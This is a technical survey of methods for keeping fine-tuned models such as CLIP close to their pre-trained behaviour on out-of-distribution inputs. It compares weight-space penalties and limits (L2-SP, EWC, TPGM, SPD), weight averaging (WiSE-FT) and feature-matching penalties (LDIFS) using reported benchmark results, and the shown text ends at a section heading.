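# Function distance and parameter distance as ways to preserve a fine-tuned model's out-of-distribution behaviour

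## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and the idea of staying close to the original model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on data for a particular task. The first round of training, called pre-training, sets the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) using a very large and varied dataset, such as web text or captioned pictures. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights using a much smaller dataset, such as satellite photographs with land-use labels or medical questions with answers. It costs far less than pre-training and usually works well for the chosen task. But the same weights also produce the model's behaviour on everything else, so that behaviour changes too, often for the worse. Researchers call this loss of performance "forgetting".

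Many remedies try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, meaning the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. Closeness can be measured as the distance between the two models' weights, internal features, logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), or outputs over a stated range of inputs.

Much of the research uses CLIP, a model that links images to text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, pre-trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers) in the same space. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false pairings. Each batch has 32,768 pairs, which gives about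 a billion false pairings per step.

This training also yields a classifier for tasks on which CLIP has had no specific training, a use known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a lemon", and the text encoder turns each caption tᵢ into a vector h(tᵢ). The image encoder turns the photograph x into g(x). A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities:

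p(class i | x) = exp(s · cos(g(x), h(tᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(g(x), h(tⱼ)))

Here s is a scale that CLIP learned in pre-training, and CLIP predicts the class with the highest probability. The caption vectors need computing only once and then serve as the weights of a linear classifier. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

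### Inputs unlike the fine-tuning data

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give the usual definitions. Let P_id be the distribution that supplied the fine-tuning data. A model's in-distribution (ID) loss is its average loss on fresh examples from P_id, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is its average loss on examples from another distribution, P_ood. Both terms are relative to the fine-tuning data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoid them because CLIP, before fine-tuning, has not been fitted to ImageNet in particular.

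When ImageNet is the fine-tuning task, four variants of the dataset commonly supply the OOD inputs. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs, on which existing classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of the classes, in forms such as paintings, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains unaltered images that a ResNet-50, an older standard classifier, gets wrong; 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures passed that filter. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues,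 2019), contains sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, fine-tuned all the weights of several CLIP models on ImageNet for ten epochs (passes through the data). For ViT-B/16, a CLIP model whose image encoder divides each picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches, accuracy changed as follows.

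| Test set | Reference model (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.33 | 81.27 | +12.94 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.91 | 70.60 | +8.69 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.70 | 66.03 | −11.67 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.93 | 36.08 | −13.85 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.22 | 45.68 | −2.54 |
| OOD average, as published | 59.44 | 54.10 | −5.34 |

(The four fine-tuned scores in fact average 54.60, so the published figure contains a slip. The fall is about five points either way.)

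The average includes a rise on V2, the dataset that most closely resembles the fine-tuning data. Even there, fine-tuning may have reduced CLIP's robustness. Recht and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on V2 is roughly 1.11 times its ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. By that rule, a classifier with the reference model's ImageNet score should get about 55.7% on V2, and CLIP scored about six points higher before fine-tuning. For the fine-tuned model the rule predicts 70.0%, and its actual score was only about half a point higher. This rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning made CLIP much more like an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

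Fine-tuning a model on photographs can make it worse at recognising paintings. Kumar and colleagues analysed how this kind of loss arises in a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which B extracts features and v, the head, combines them into an answer. Gradient descent changes B only along directions that the training inputs span, so for any direction u at right angles to all of them, Bu does not change. The head, meanwhile, adapts to the altered features. For an OOD input with a large component along u, the model therefore combines old features with a new head that no longer fits them. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy ID and 59% OOD, against 83% and 66% for training the head alone. The theory assumes that the head starts from random or zero values, which makes the mismatch worse, but Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's caption-derived head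 and still lost about five points under shift. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) still describe a trade-off between ID gains and OOD robustness in mainstream ways of fine-tuning CLIP-like models.

Fine-tuning can also improve accuracy outside its own data. Two further tests come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications. In WILDS-iWildCam, the model identifies which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera, and the OOD test uses cameras absent from the training set. In WILDS-FMoW, it classifies satellite images into 62 building or land-use types, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. CLIP does poorly on both before fine-tuning. In the runs by Yuan and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the OOD accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 15.23% to 64.13% on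 iWildCam and from 23.53% to 61.19% on FMoW. A method that kept the model too close to its starting point would have prevented much of this improvement.

### The penalised objective and its main rival

The common remedy adds a term to the training loss. If θ stands for the weights during fine-tuning and θ₀ for those of the reference model, training looks for the θ that minimises

L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

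where L_task measures error on the new task, D is some distance from the reference model, and λ ≥ 0 sets the price of moving away. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, the result approaches a model with no distance from the reference at all, and so, for most choices of D, a model that has learned nothing. Radford and colleagues ran into that end of the scale. They tried to improve CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a few labelled examples per class while penalising the squared distance from its original weights. The search for the best λ often chose a value so large that they got the zero-shot classifier back.

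Between the extremes, λ sets a compromise that can be written down for a simple enough model. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues treat CLIP's encoders as linear and penalise squared changes in the image vectors of the fine-tuning data. Within the directions that those images span, the solution is λ/(1+λ) times the reference weights plus 1/(1+λ) times the weights that best fit the new task. In all other directions, the weights do not change, whatever the value of λ. Real networks are not linear, and a different D gives a different compromise, so the choice of distance might matter.

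The main alternative leaves training alone and repairs the model afterwards. WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues, fine-tunes in the ordinary way to reach weights θ₁ and then averages the old and new weights one by one:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks typically gives a model that does no better than guessing. It works here, apparently because the two sets of weights share a starting point and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. For a large CLIP model, average accuracy over five ImageNet shifts (the four above and ObjectNet, a set of objects in varied scenes) was 73.4% zero-shot and 68.6% after fine-tuning. Averaging the weights at α = 0.5 gave 76.9%. ImageNet accuracy also rose slightly, from 86.2% to 86.8%.

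That result does not fit easily with a simple reading of "stay close". The averaged model is exactly half as far from the reference weights as the fine-tuned model, and it is more accurate on shifted images than the reference model, whose distance is zero, so moving some way from the starting point helped. Whether the averaged model counts as preserving the reference model's behaviour depends on which aspects of that behaviour one wanted to keep.

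### Two meanings of "intact"

Preserving OOD behaviour can mean keeping accuracy on OOD inputs as high as it was before fine-tuning or, more strictly, keeping the model's outputs on those inputs the same.

Take 1,000 sketches. The reference model labels 600 correctly, and so does the fine-tuned model, so accuracy is 60% before and after. Suppose, however, that fine-tuning spoiled 100 answers that had been right, repaired 100 that had been wrong, and replaced 50 wrong answers with different wrong ones. A quarter of all the answers have changed and accuracy has not moved. The reverse cannot happen, since only a changed answer can gain or lose a mark: accuracy never shifts by more than the share of answers that differ. Identical outputs therefore guarantee identical accuracy, while identical accuracy guarantees very little about outputs. (Outputs can also drift without any answer changing, as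 when the probability of the winning class drops from 0.9 to 0.6.)

Something similar happens in language models after compression, which lets a model use fewer resources to run by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of reducing precision on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The changes in the two directions nearly cancel because a model's wrong answers tend to be close calls, which change more easily. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general-knowledge exam and 5.0% of the right ones. Dutta and colleagues therefore distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare a model with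 its original.

A distance between outputs can measure the second kind of change quite directly. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable next token changed was close to the total variation between the two models, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the models' probabilities. Felicio states that these figures measure changes in decisions, not quality on a task.

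This may not carry over to fine-tuning. Compression acts rather like noise. Felicio found that it narrowed the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it widened it. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the new task's labels, and its gains and losses elsewhere may not cancel, as the ImageNet-A scores show. Still, Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models often disagree on individual images, with one of them right, both on ImageNet and on its shifted variants.

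Whether to preserve a model's OOD accuracy or its OOD outputs depends on the use. A wildlife survey needs correct species names, so copying a reference model that misclassifies half the images in ImageNet-A, or 85% of those from new wildlife cameras, has no value in itself. Someone who has tested a model at length and wants the tests to remain valid after an update has reason to want the same outputs. So does anyone who lacks correct answers to score OOD outputs against.

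### What would make a distance a good proxy

A distance is a good proxy if, among fine-tuned models that do equally well on the new task, a smaller value goes with better-preserved OOD behaviour, in whichever of the two senses is at issue. The models must do equally well because otherwise the reference model would always come out best, despite not having learned the task, and any half-trained model would look good beside a finished one. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) from a very small value to a moderate one, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points and accuracy under shift fell by 8. Almost any measure of distance would presumably have grown too, so comparing those runs could hardly distinguish a good measure from a bad one. Another pair of their runs is a better test, because the two differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much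 as 8 under shift. A useful distance should be smaller for the model that did better under shift.

Passing this test shows only that a distance is a good predictor, meaning that it ranks finished models correctly when measured after training. Being a good penalty is harder, because training then reduces the distance directly. For example, across many ordinary fine-tuning runs, the models whose outputs changed least on photographs might also have changed least on sketches, simply because some runs went further than others. Change on photographs would then predict change on sketches very well. But if the loss penalised change on photographs, the model might learn to reproduce the old outputs on photographs while its outputs on sketches drifted as before. Conversely, a crude distance may rank finished models badly and still restrain training in a useful way. A predictor can also use any inputs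 available at evaluation, whereas a penalty can use only those available during training, which seldom include the OOD inputs that matter.

Experiments sometimes mix the question of whether a distance predicts damage with the question of whether penalising that distance prevents it. Yuan and colleagues use evidence on both to argue for function distance. They shift CLIP in random directions and measure the damage, which tests prediction, and they train with competing penalties, which tests prevention. Good results on either test are not evidence of good results on the other.

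## Distance between parameters

Parameter distance compares the fine-tuned weights with the reference weights number by number. It is the easiest distance to compute because nobody has to find images or text on which to run the two models. It is harder to establish how closely parameter distance tracks differences in the models' behaviour.

### Penalties and limits on weight change

The best-known version is L2-SP, which Xuhong Li, Yves Grandvalet and Franck Davoine proposed in 2018 (SP stands for "starting point"). It adds the squared distance from the reference weights to the training loss:

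L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, apply it at each training step, after the ordinary update. If that update takes the weights to θ̃, the penalty pulls them part of the way back:

θ ← θ̃ − λη(θ̃ − θ₀)

where η is the learning rate. Ordinary weight decay has the same form with zero in place of θ₀, so it shrinks the weights instead of holding them near the reference model. It is no substitute. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026), CLIP averaged 60.2% accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 16 labelled images per class with AdamW, a common optimiser that includes weight decay, it averaged 32.3% at the best of three decay strengths. (The learning rate was 10⁻⁴, ten times what Asadollahzadeh and colleagues used on ImageNet, which may account for some of the collapse.)

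L2-SP charges the same price for a change of 0.01 in any weight. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed for networks that learn several tasks in turn, sets a separate price for each:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is high if a small change in weight i would greatly alter the model's output probabilities on examples from the earlier task.

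Other methods set a maximum distance instead of a price. The trainable projected gradient method (TPGM), from Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, gives each layer l a radius γₗ and requires ‖θₗ − θ₀,ₗ‖ ≤ γₗ. Whenever an update takes a layer outside its radius, a projection scales the change back:

θₗ ← θ₀,ₗ + (θₗ − θ₀,ₗ) / max(1, ‖θₗ − θ₀,ₗ‖/γₗ)

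A ViT-Base model has 154 separate groups of weights, so even two candidate radii for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations, too many to search by trial and error. TPGM therefore learns the radii by gradient descent on validation data while holding the weights fixed. On CLIP, it learned small radii for layers near the input and larger ones for layers near the output.

Fast trainable projection (FTP) drops the separate validation loop. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, use each new training batch to adjust the radii before the weights have been fitted to it, and reuse gradients that training computes anyway. This made training about 35% faster than with TPGM. FTP limits every row wᵢ of a weight matrix separately, by the sum of its absolute changes:

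wᵢ ← w₀,ᵢ + min(1, γ/‖wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ‖₁) · (wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ)

Selective projection decay (SPD), the method that Tian, Huang and Kira propose in place of L2-SP, restrains only some layers at any one time. For each layer it computes c = −gᵀ(θ − θ₀), where g is the gradient of the task loss. A negative c means that moving further out along the layer's present direction would raise the loss. Only then does SPD apply a penalty:

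θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), with r = max(0, d_new − d_old)/d_new

Here d_old and d_new are the layer's distances from the reference weights before and after the update. At λ = 1, the layer can change direction but can't end the step farther from the reference weights than it started. Layers with a positive c are unconstrained.

### What a small move guarantees

The case for all these methods rests on smoothness. Suppose that some constant L satisfies

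‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ − θ₀‖

for every input x. A limit on weight change then limits the change in outputs everywhere, on sketches as much as on photographs, and nobody has to collect any sketches. A distance measured on sample inputs comes with no such guarantee. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, assume a bound of this kind for CLIP's encoder.

For a single linear layer, Tian and colleagues derive a similar bound from FTP's row limits. Let wᵢ and w₀,ᵢ be row i of the fine-tuned and reference weights, and let Δhᵢ be the difference between the two models in output i. For any two inputs x and x′, Δhᵢ(x) − Δhᵢ(x′) = (wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ) · (x − x′), which cannot exceed ‖wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ‖₁ times the largest change in any input coordinate. A small limit on ‖wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ‖₁ therefore keeps the fine-tuned layer from becoming much more sensitive to its input than the reference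 layer. In a deep network, later layers multiply the changes made by earlier ones, so the constant L depends on the weights.

A network with two weights shows how much this matters. Let f(x) = a · relu(bx), where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If a and b are positive, the output for any positive x is abx. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore compute the same function, although they are √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9.05 apart. The weights (100, 0.01) also compute it, but adding 0.01 to b there doubles every positive output, even though this change is about 900 times shorter than the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The smoothness bound still holds at each point, but it is a hundred times looser in b at (100, 0.01) than at (1, 1).

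Any network with relu units can be rescaled this way, one hidden unit at a time. Transformers such as CLIP's allow a similar rescaling in their attention layers. Attention scores, which determine how much one part of the input draws on another, are products of "query" and "key" vectors, so doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every score unchanged.

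One defence of parameter distance is that fine-tuning starts at the reference weights and need not reach these distant weights that compute the same function. This is largely right for plain gradient descent, because the loss is constant along a symmetry and so its gradient has no component in that direction. In the example, the gradient is proportional to (b, a) and the symmetry runs along (a, −b), so their dot product is ab − ab = 0. With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant throughout training. A run that starts at (1, 1) therefore keeps a equal to b, and the further it moves in either direction, the more the output changes.

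This reply resolves the problem of the twins but not the unequal sensitivity. From (100, 0.01), the gradient points almost entirely along b, where a short move has the largest effect. The reply also doesn't fully apply to Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for CLIP. They divide each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the first step from (10, 0.1) changes a and b by equal amounts and runs partly along the symmetry.

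Real models are also much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) nudged the weights of language models and measured how far the models' preference for correct answers shifted. Nudges along directions taken from gradients had clear effects, while the effects of nudges along random directions were smaller than the numerical noise of running the model.

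Even in a linear model, a weight limit can restrain changes that do no harm. Tian and colleagues analyse a projected model that keeps a fraction α of the move from θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ, and they bound its expected error by

(1 − α) · ε · τ + (ε + α‖θ − θ₀‖) · τ⊥

where ε is the distance from the reference weights to the ideal ones. The average input has a component of size τ within the directions that the training data span and one of size τ⊥ outside them. Keeping more of the move reduces the first term and raises the second, which looks like a reason to stay close when OOD inputs have a large outside component. But gradient descent does not change such a model's response to the outside component at all, however large ‖θ − θ₀‖ becomes.

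### Weighting each change by its effect

EWC's weights Fᵢ address the unequal sensitivity, and for small moves they bring parameter distance close to a function distance. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y for input x, and let δ = θ − θ₀. A standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Forward KL, or KL(reference, fine-tuned), is the average of log p_θ₀(y|x) − log p_θ(y|x) over outputs drawn from the reference model. To second order in δ,

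log p_θ ≈ log p_θ₀ + δᵀ∇log p_θ₀ + ½ δᵀ(∇² log p_θ₀)δ

Probabilities always sum to one, so the middle term averages to zero: Σ p∇log p = Σ∇p = 0. For the same reason, the average of −∇² log p equals the average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ. This matrix, averaged over inputs too, is the Fisher information matrix F, and what remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Reverse KL has the same approximation. The Fisher-weighted distance thus approximates the average change in the model's output probabilities over the inputs used to compute F.

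The two-weight network fits this scheme if its output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. F then has diagonal entries mb² and ma² and off-diagonal entries mab, where m is the average of x² with negative inputs counted as zero. At (100, 0.01), the penalty for changing b is a hundred million times the penalty for an equal change in a, whereas L2-SP penalizes both changes equally.

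EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix for 100 million weights would have 10¹⁶ entries. The full matrix gives no penalty to a tiny move along the symmetry, (εa, −εb), but EWC penalises it although no output changes. For the long move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), even the full matrix is wrong: it predicts a divergence of about 33m when the true value is zero.

The choice of inputs limits EWC too. Preserving all of CLIP's pre-trained behaviour would require computing F on its pre-training data, which OpenAI has not released. If F is computed on the fine-tuning photographs instead, EWC approximates function distance only on photographs. A weight that matters only for sketches then receives a low Fᵢ and can move almost freely. L2-SP is cruder, but it would still penalize changes to that weight.

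Any formula built from derivatives at the starting point also becomes less reliable as the weights move. Su and Zhang tested how soon this happens in language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. For each fact the model was meant to retain, they tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest alternative. They shifted the trainable weights slightly along eight directions, replayed the training and recorded how each margin changed. They then used these changes to build a first-order model. For new small shifts, the correlation between its predicted effects and the measured ones was 0.974 to 0.998.

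Five predictions of forgetting based on that model nevertheless failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest change on which Su and Zhang had validated their predictive model. They also prove that using more derivatives would not help in general, because two smooth training processes can match to any order near the start and still differ in how often they later lead to a given event.

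The first-order model did work for some facts. No fact was lost in the 44,976 checks where a margin's responses changed little during training compared with the margin itself. The responses changed by more than that for all 34 facts that broke the simplest of Su and Zhang's bounds on forgetting. Su and Zhang modelled margins, not the quadratic KL formula, so the factor of 18 does not transfer directly to EWC. But F consists of the same kind of first derivatives, and it goes out of date when they change. Their runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Under Adam, the responses stopped being proportional to the shifts after about ten steps, so the local approximation may fail sooner in ordinary fine-tuning.

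### The origin of the "poor proxy" claim

The claim that parameter distance is a poor proxy for function distance goes back to Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*. They raised it as an untested possibility, then compared the two distances directly. They defined function distance as the root mean square difference between two models' output probabilities on a batch of validation images. A few hundred images were enough to estimate it to within a few percent.

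They trained a convolutional network (an older type of image model) from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared changes in its weights with changes in its function at three scales. Between single updates, the two were correlated late in training but less so early on, when the network learned fastest. Between successive epochs, the correlation was negative for most of training, so the outputs tended to move less in epochs when the weights moved further. Over training as a whole, distance from the initial function clearly increased with distance from the initial weights. At all three scales, a given weight change altered the function more early in training than later, and the ratio of function change to weight change settled only around epoch 60, when test error stopped improving.

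Benjamin and colleagues also trained networks from three different random starts. The networks' weights began far apart and moved further apart, but their functions were nearly the same at the start and at first changed in nearly the same way. Networks with distant weights can therefore compute nearly the same function in practice. However, these networks came from separate runs, whereas a fine-tuned model has only one reference.

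Fine-tuning penalties measure distance from a fixed starting point, so the third scale is the relevant one, and the proxy did reasonably well there. That result is weaker support than it seems, because both distances tend to grow with time within a single run, and the experiment did not compare runs that had learned the task equally well. The experiment also gives no direct evidence on whether weight distance tracks changes in a pre-trained model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs, because the network started from random weights and the images came from the same distribution as its training data.

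Their comparison of penalties also gave only mixed support for calling parameter distance a "poor proxy". A small network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Penalising changes in its outputs on 1,024 stored examples preserved the first task better than EWC did, but no better than Synaptic Intelligence, which, like EWC, penalises weight changes according to their importance.

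### How weight constraints perform on CLIP

Uniform penalties have done poorly on CLIP. In 2026 experiments by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet lowered average accuracy on the four shifted datasets from 59.46% to 57.08%. L2-SP raised it to 57.34%, recovering about a tenth of the loss. Self-distillation, which penalises departures from the reference model's features and outputs, reached 59.55%, but its ImageNet accuracy was 0.8 points lower. L2-SP and plain fine-tuning had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (82.87% and 82.83%), so the penalty weight λ may have been too small to have much effect.

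An older experiment by Tian and colleagues speaks against that explanation. They fine-tuned CLIP on the clip-art images in DomainNet, which contains pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles, and tested it on photographs, sketches, quick drawings and paintings. Raising λ in L2-SP cut the weight distance from 0.59 to 0.24, but OOD accuracy stayed between 40.5% and 41.8% throughout. Still larger values of λ lowered it, because the model no longer learned the task properly. With SPD, the outcome at the same distance was quite different:

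| Method, at weight distance 0.34 | Clip art (ID, %) | Other styles (OOD, %) |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 78.90 | 41.13 |
| SPD | 80.67 | 45.27 |

These two models are equally far from the reference weights, but the one that learned the task slightly better is also four points more accurate under shift. Total weight distance cannot explain this gap, so it must come from which weights moved and in what direction. L2-SP can still help, however. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on DomainNet's photographs, L2-SP raised average OOD accuracy from 34.2% to 38.3%, and TPGM reached 39.7%.

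Chopra and colleagues recently compared the layer-by-layer methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Zsolt Kira co-wrote this comparison as well as the TPGM, FTP and SPD papers. The table gives relative weight distance, ‖θ − θ₀‖/‖θ₀‖, and its last column averages results over eight tasks the model was not fine-tuned on, such as recognising flowers, cars and aircraft.

| Model | Weight distance | ImageNet (%) | V2, Sketch and R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Eight other tasks (%) |
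|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 63.35 | 55.58 | 32.69 | 59.31 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.38 | 74.86 | 55.98 | 22.47 | 57.21 |
| TPGM | 0.11 | 74.13 | 56.90 | 32.38 | 58.23 |
| SPD | not given | 73.68 | 56.59 | 32.07 | 58.01 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.08 | 70.20 | 56.06 | 32.60 | 60.40 |

TPGM kept 94% of the gain on ImageNet and avoided nearly all of the ten-point loss on ImageNet-A. It also prevented about half the damage on the eight other tasks. WiSE-FT did better than the reference model on those tasks, but lost more than four points on ImageNet. A well-designed limit on weights can evidently preserve much of a model's OOD accuracy, even if the distance it uses is flawed.

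Weight averaging, as in WiSE-FT, only partly preserves how CLIP represents images. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's internal image vectors before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry. The score was 0.40 after plain fine-tuning and 0.83 after weight averaging. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such vectors down into recognisable features, to check how many of the original features were still active. Plain fine-tuning left 19% of them active, and weight averaging left 43%.

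## Distance between features and between logits

Feature distance and logit distance both compare what two models compute from the same input. They therefore measure behaviour more directly than parameter distance does, but they require a choice of inputs. Most of the methods below use the fine-tuning data.

### The feature-distortion account

Much of the interest in features comes from a 2022 theory by Kumar and colleagues, in which fine-tuning changes the features of some inputs but not others, then fits one head to both the changed and unchanged features. They attributed the damage to starting from a random head, which is far from any useful value. Because the head and features train together, correcting the head also changes the features. Their remedy, LP-FT, trains the head alone on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole model. In their linear model, if the pre-trained features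 are perfect, LP-FT has no OOD error at any stage of fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning from a random head always has some.

They tested this on Living-17, a task with 17 kinds of animal. The training photographs of bears, for example, show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD ones show brown bears and polar bears. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of a ResNet-50 by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009, about 17 to 19 times less. Across ten distribution shifts, LP-FT averaged 68.9% OOD accuracy, almost ten points above ordinary fine-tuning, and its ID accuracy was also slightly higher.

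These numbers support the remedy better than the explanation. The theory depends on ID features moving while OOD features mostly stay in place, but the OOD features moved 89% as far. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, found the reverse of the theory's pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP's vision transformers on DomainNet's photographs. The features of paintings, sketches and other shifted images moved further than those of photographs. They suspect the mismatch comes from the theory's assumptions of a linear network and OOD inputs orthogonal to the training data.

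### LDIFS: matching features at several depths

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, turned feature distance into a penalty. Their method, LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), adds λ · d to the task loss, where

d(θ, θ₀) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ₀(xᵢ)‖²

The xᵢ are fine-tuning images, and Φ joins activations from five points spread through the image encoder. In CLIP ViT-B/32, each point supplies 50 vectors of 768 numbers. LDIFS concatenates these into one vector of 38,400 numbers and scales it to length 1, so Φ has 192,000 entries. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. LDIFS therefore penalises changes in the direction of the activations at each point, taken as a single vector, but not changes in their overall size.

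Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on ten tasks: car models, textures, satellite images (EuroSAT), aerial scenes (RESISC45), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and ImageNet. They measured forgetting by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's frozen features for a different task, once before fine-tuning and once after. If the probe's accuracy falls, the features separate that task's classes less well than before.

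| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task, mean of ten (%) | Change on other tasks, mean of ten (points) | Change on other tasks after SVHN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.9 | −4.4 | −11.1 |
| Plain, head trained first | 91.6 | −2.6 | −8.7 |
| L2-SP, head trained first | 90.7 | +0.3 | −2.1 |
| LDIFS, head trained first | 91.7 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Training the head first removed some of the forgetting, even in CLIP, but either penalty removed far more. LDIFS was also about a point more accurate than L2-SP on the new tasks, so its lower forgetting doesn't come from having learned less. L2-SP forgot less in two cases, after fine-tuning on car models and on CIFAR-100, but it was 1.4 and 2.1 points less accurate than LDIFS on those tasks.

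Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned nine pre-trained models on ImageNet, and LDIFS caused the least forgetting in every one. The gap was widest in a model pre-trained to fill in hidden patches of images. It lost 5.1 points on other tasks with plain fine-tuning, 3.0 with L2-SP and 0.9 with LDIFS. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the reference model, as WiSE-FT does, reduced forgetting further for all the methods without changing their order.

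The idea for LDIFS came from observing L2-SP during training. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the models moved steadily away from the reference model in both weights and features. Under L2-SP, they first moved away and then partly returned by both measures, and their accuracy on other tasks fell and then recovered. A likely reason is that the gradient of the task loss shrinks as the model fits its data, while the L2-SP penalty keeps pulling the weights towards their old values.

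Those runs can't show whether weight distance or feature distance matters, because the two moved together. On EuroSAT, LDIFS finished further from the reference weights than L2-SP but closer in features. Its probes on other tasks gained 1.3 points, while those for L2-SP lost 0.9, so feature distance was the better guide to performance on other tasks here. The LDIFS features also stayed close to the reference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, although the penalty had used only satellite images.

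Penalising changes in only the last layer's features worked much less well. Mukhoti and colleagues found that this version left the features at other depths free to change, and they conclude that the shallower layers hold some of what CLIP has learned. Matching the earlier layers should do little to preserve outputs on satellite images beyond what matching the final features does, because the classifier receives only the final features. It may still help on other images. A network can compute the same final features for satellite images through different intermediate steps, and those steps may treat other images differently. Matching several layers rules out many of these alternatives.

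Older methods show a similar weakness. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) penalises changes in the model's scores for old classes, and less-forgetting learning (LFL) penalises changes in the last layer's features. After training on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and aerial scenes in turn, CLIP lost 4.2 points on six other tasks with Learning without Forgetting and 3.8 with LFL, but gained 0.1 with LDIFS.

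### Penalties on CLIP's match with text

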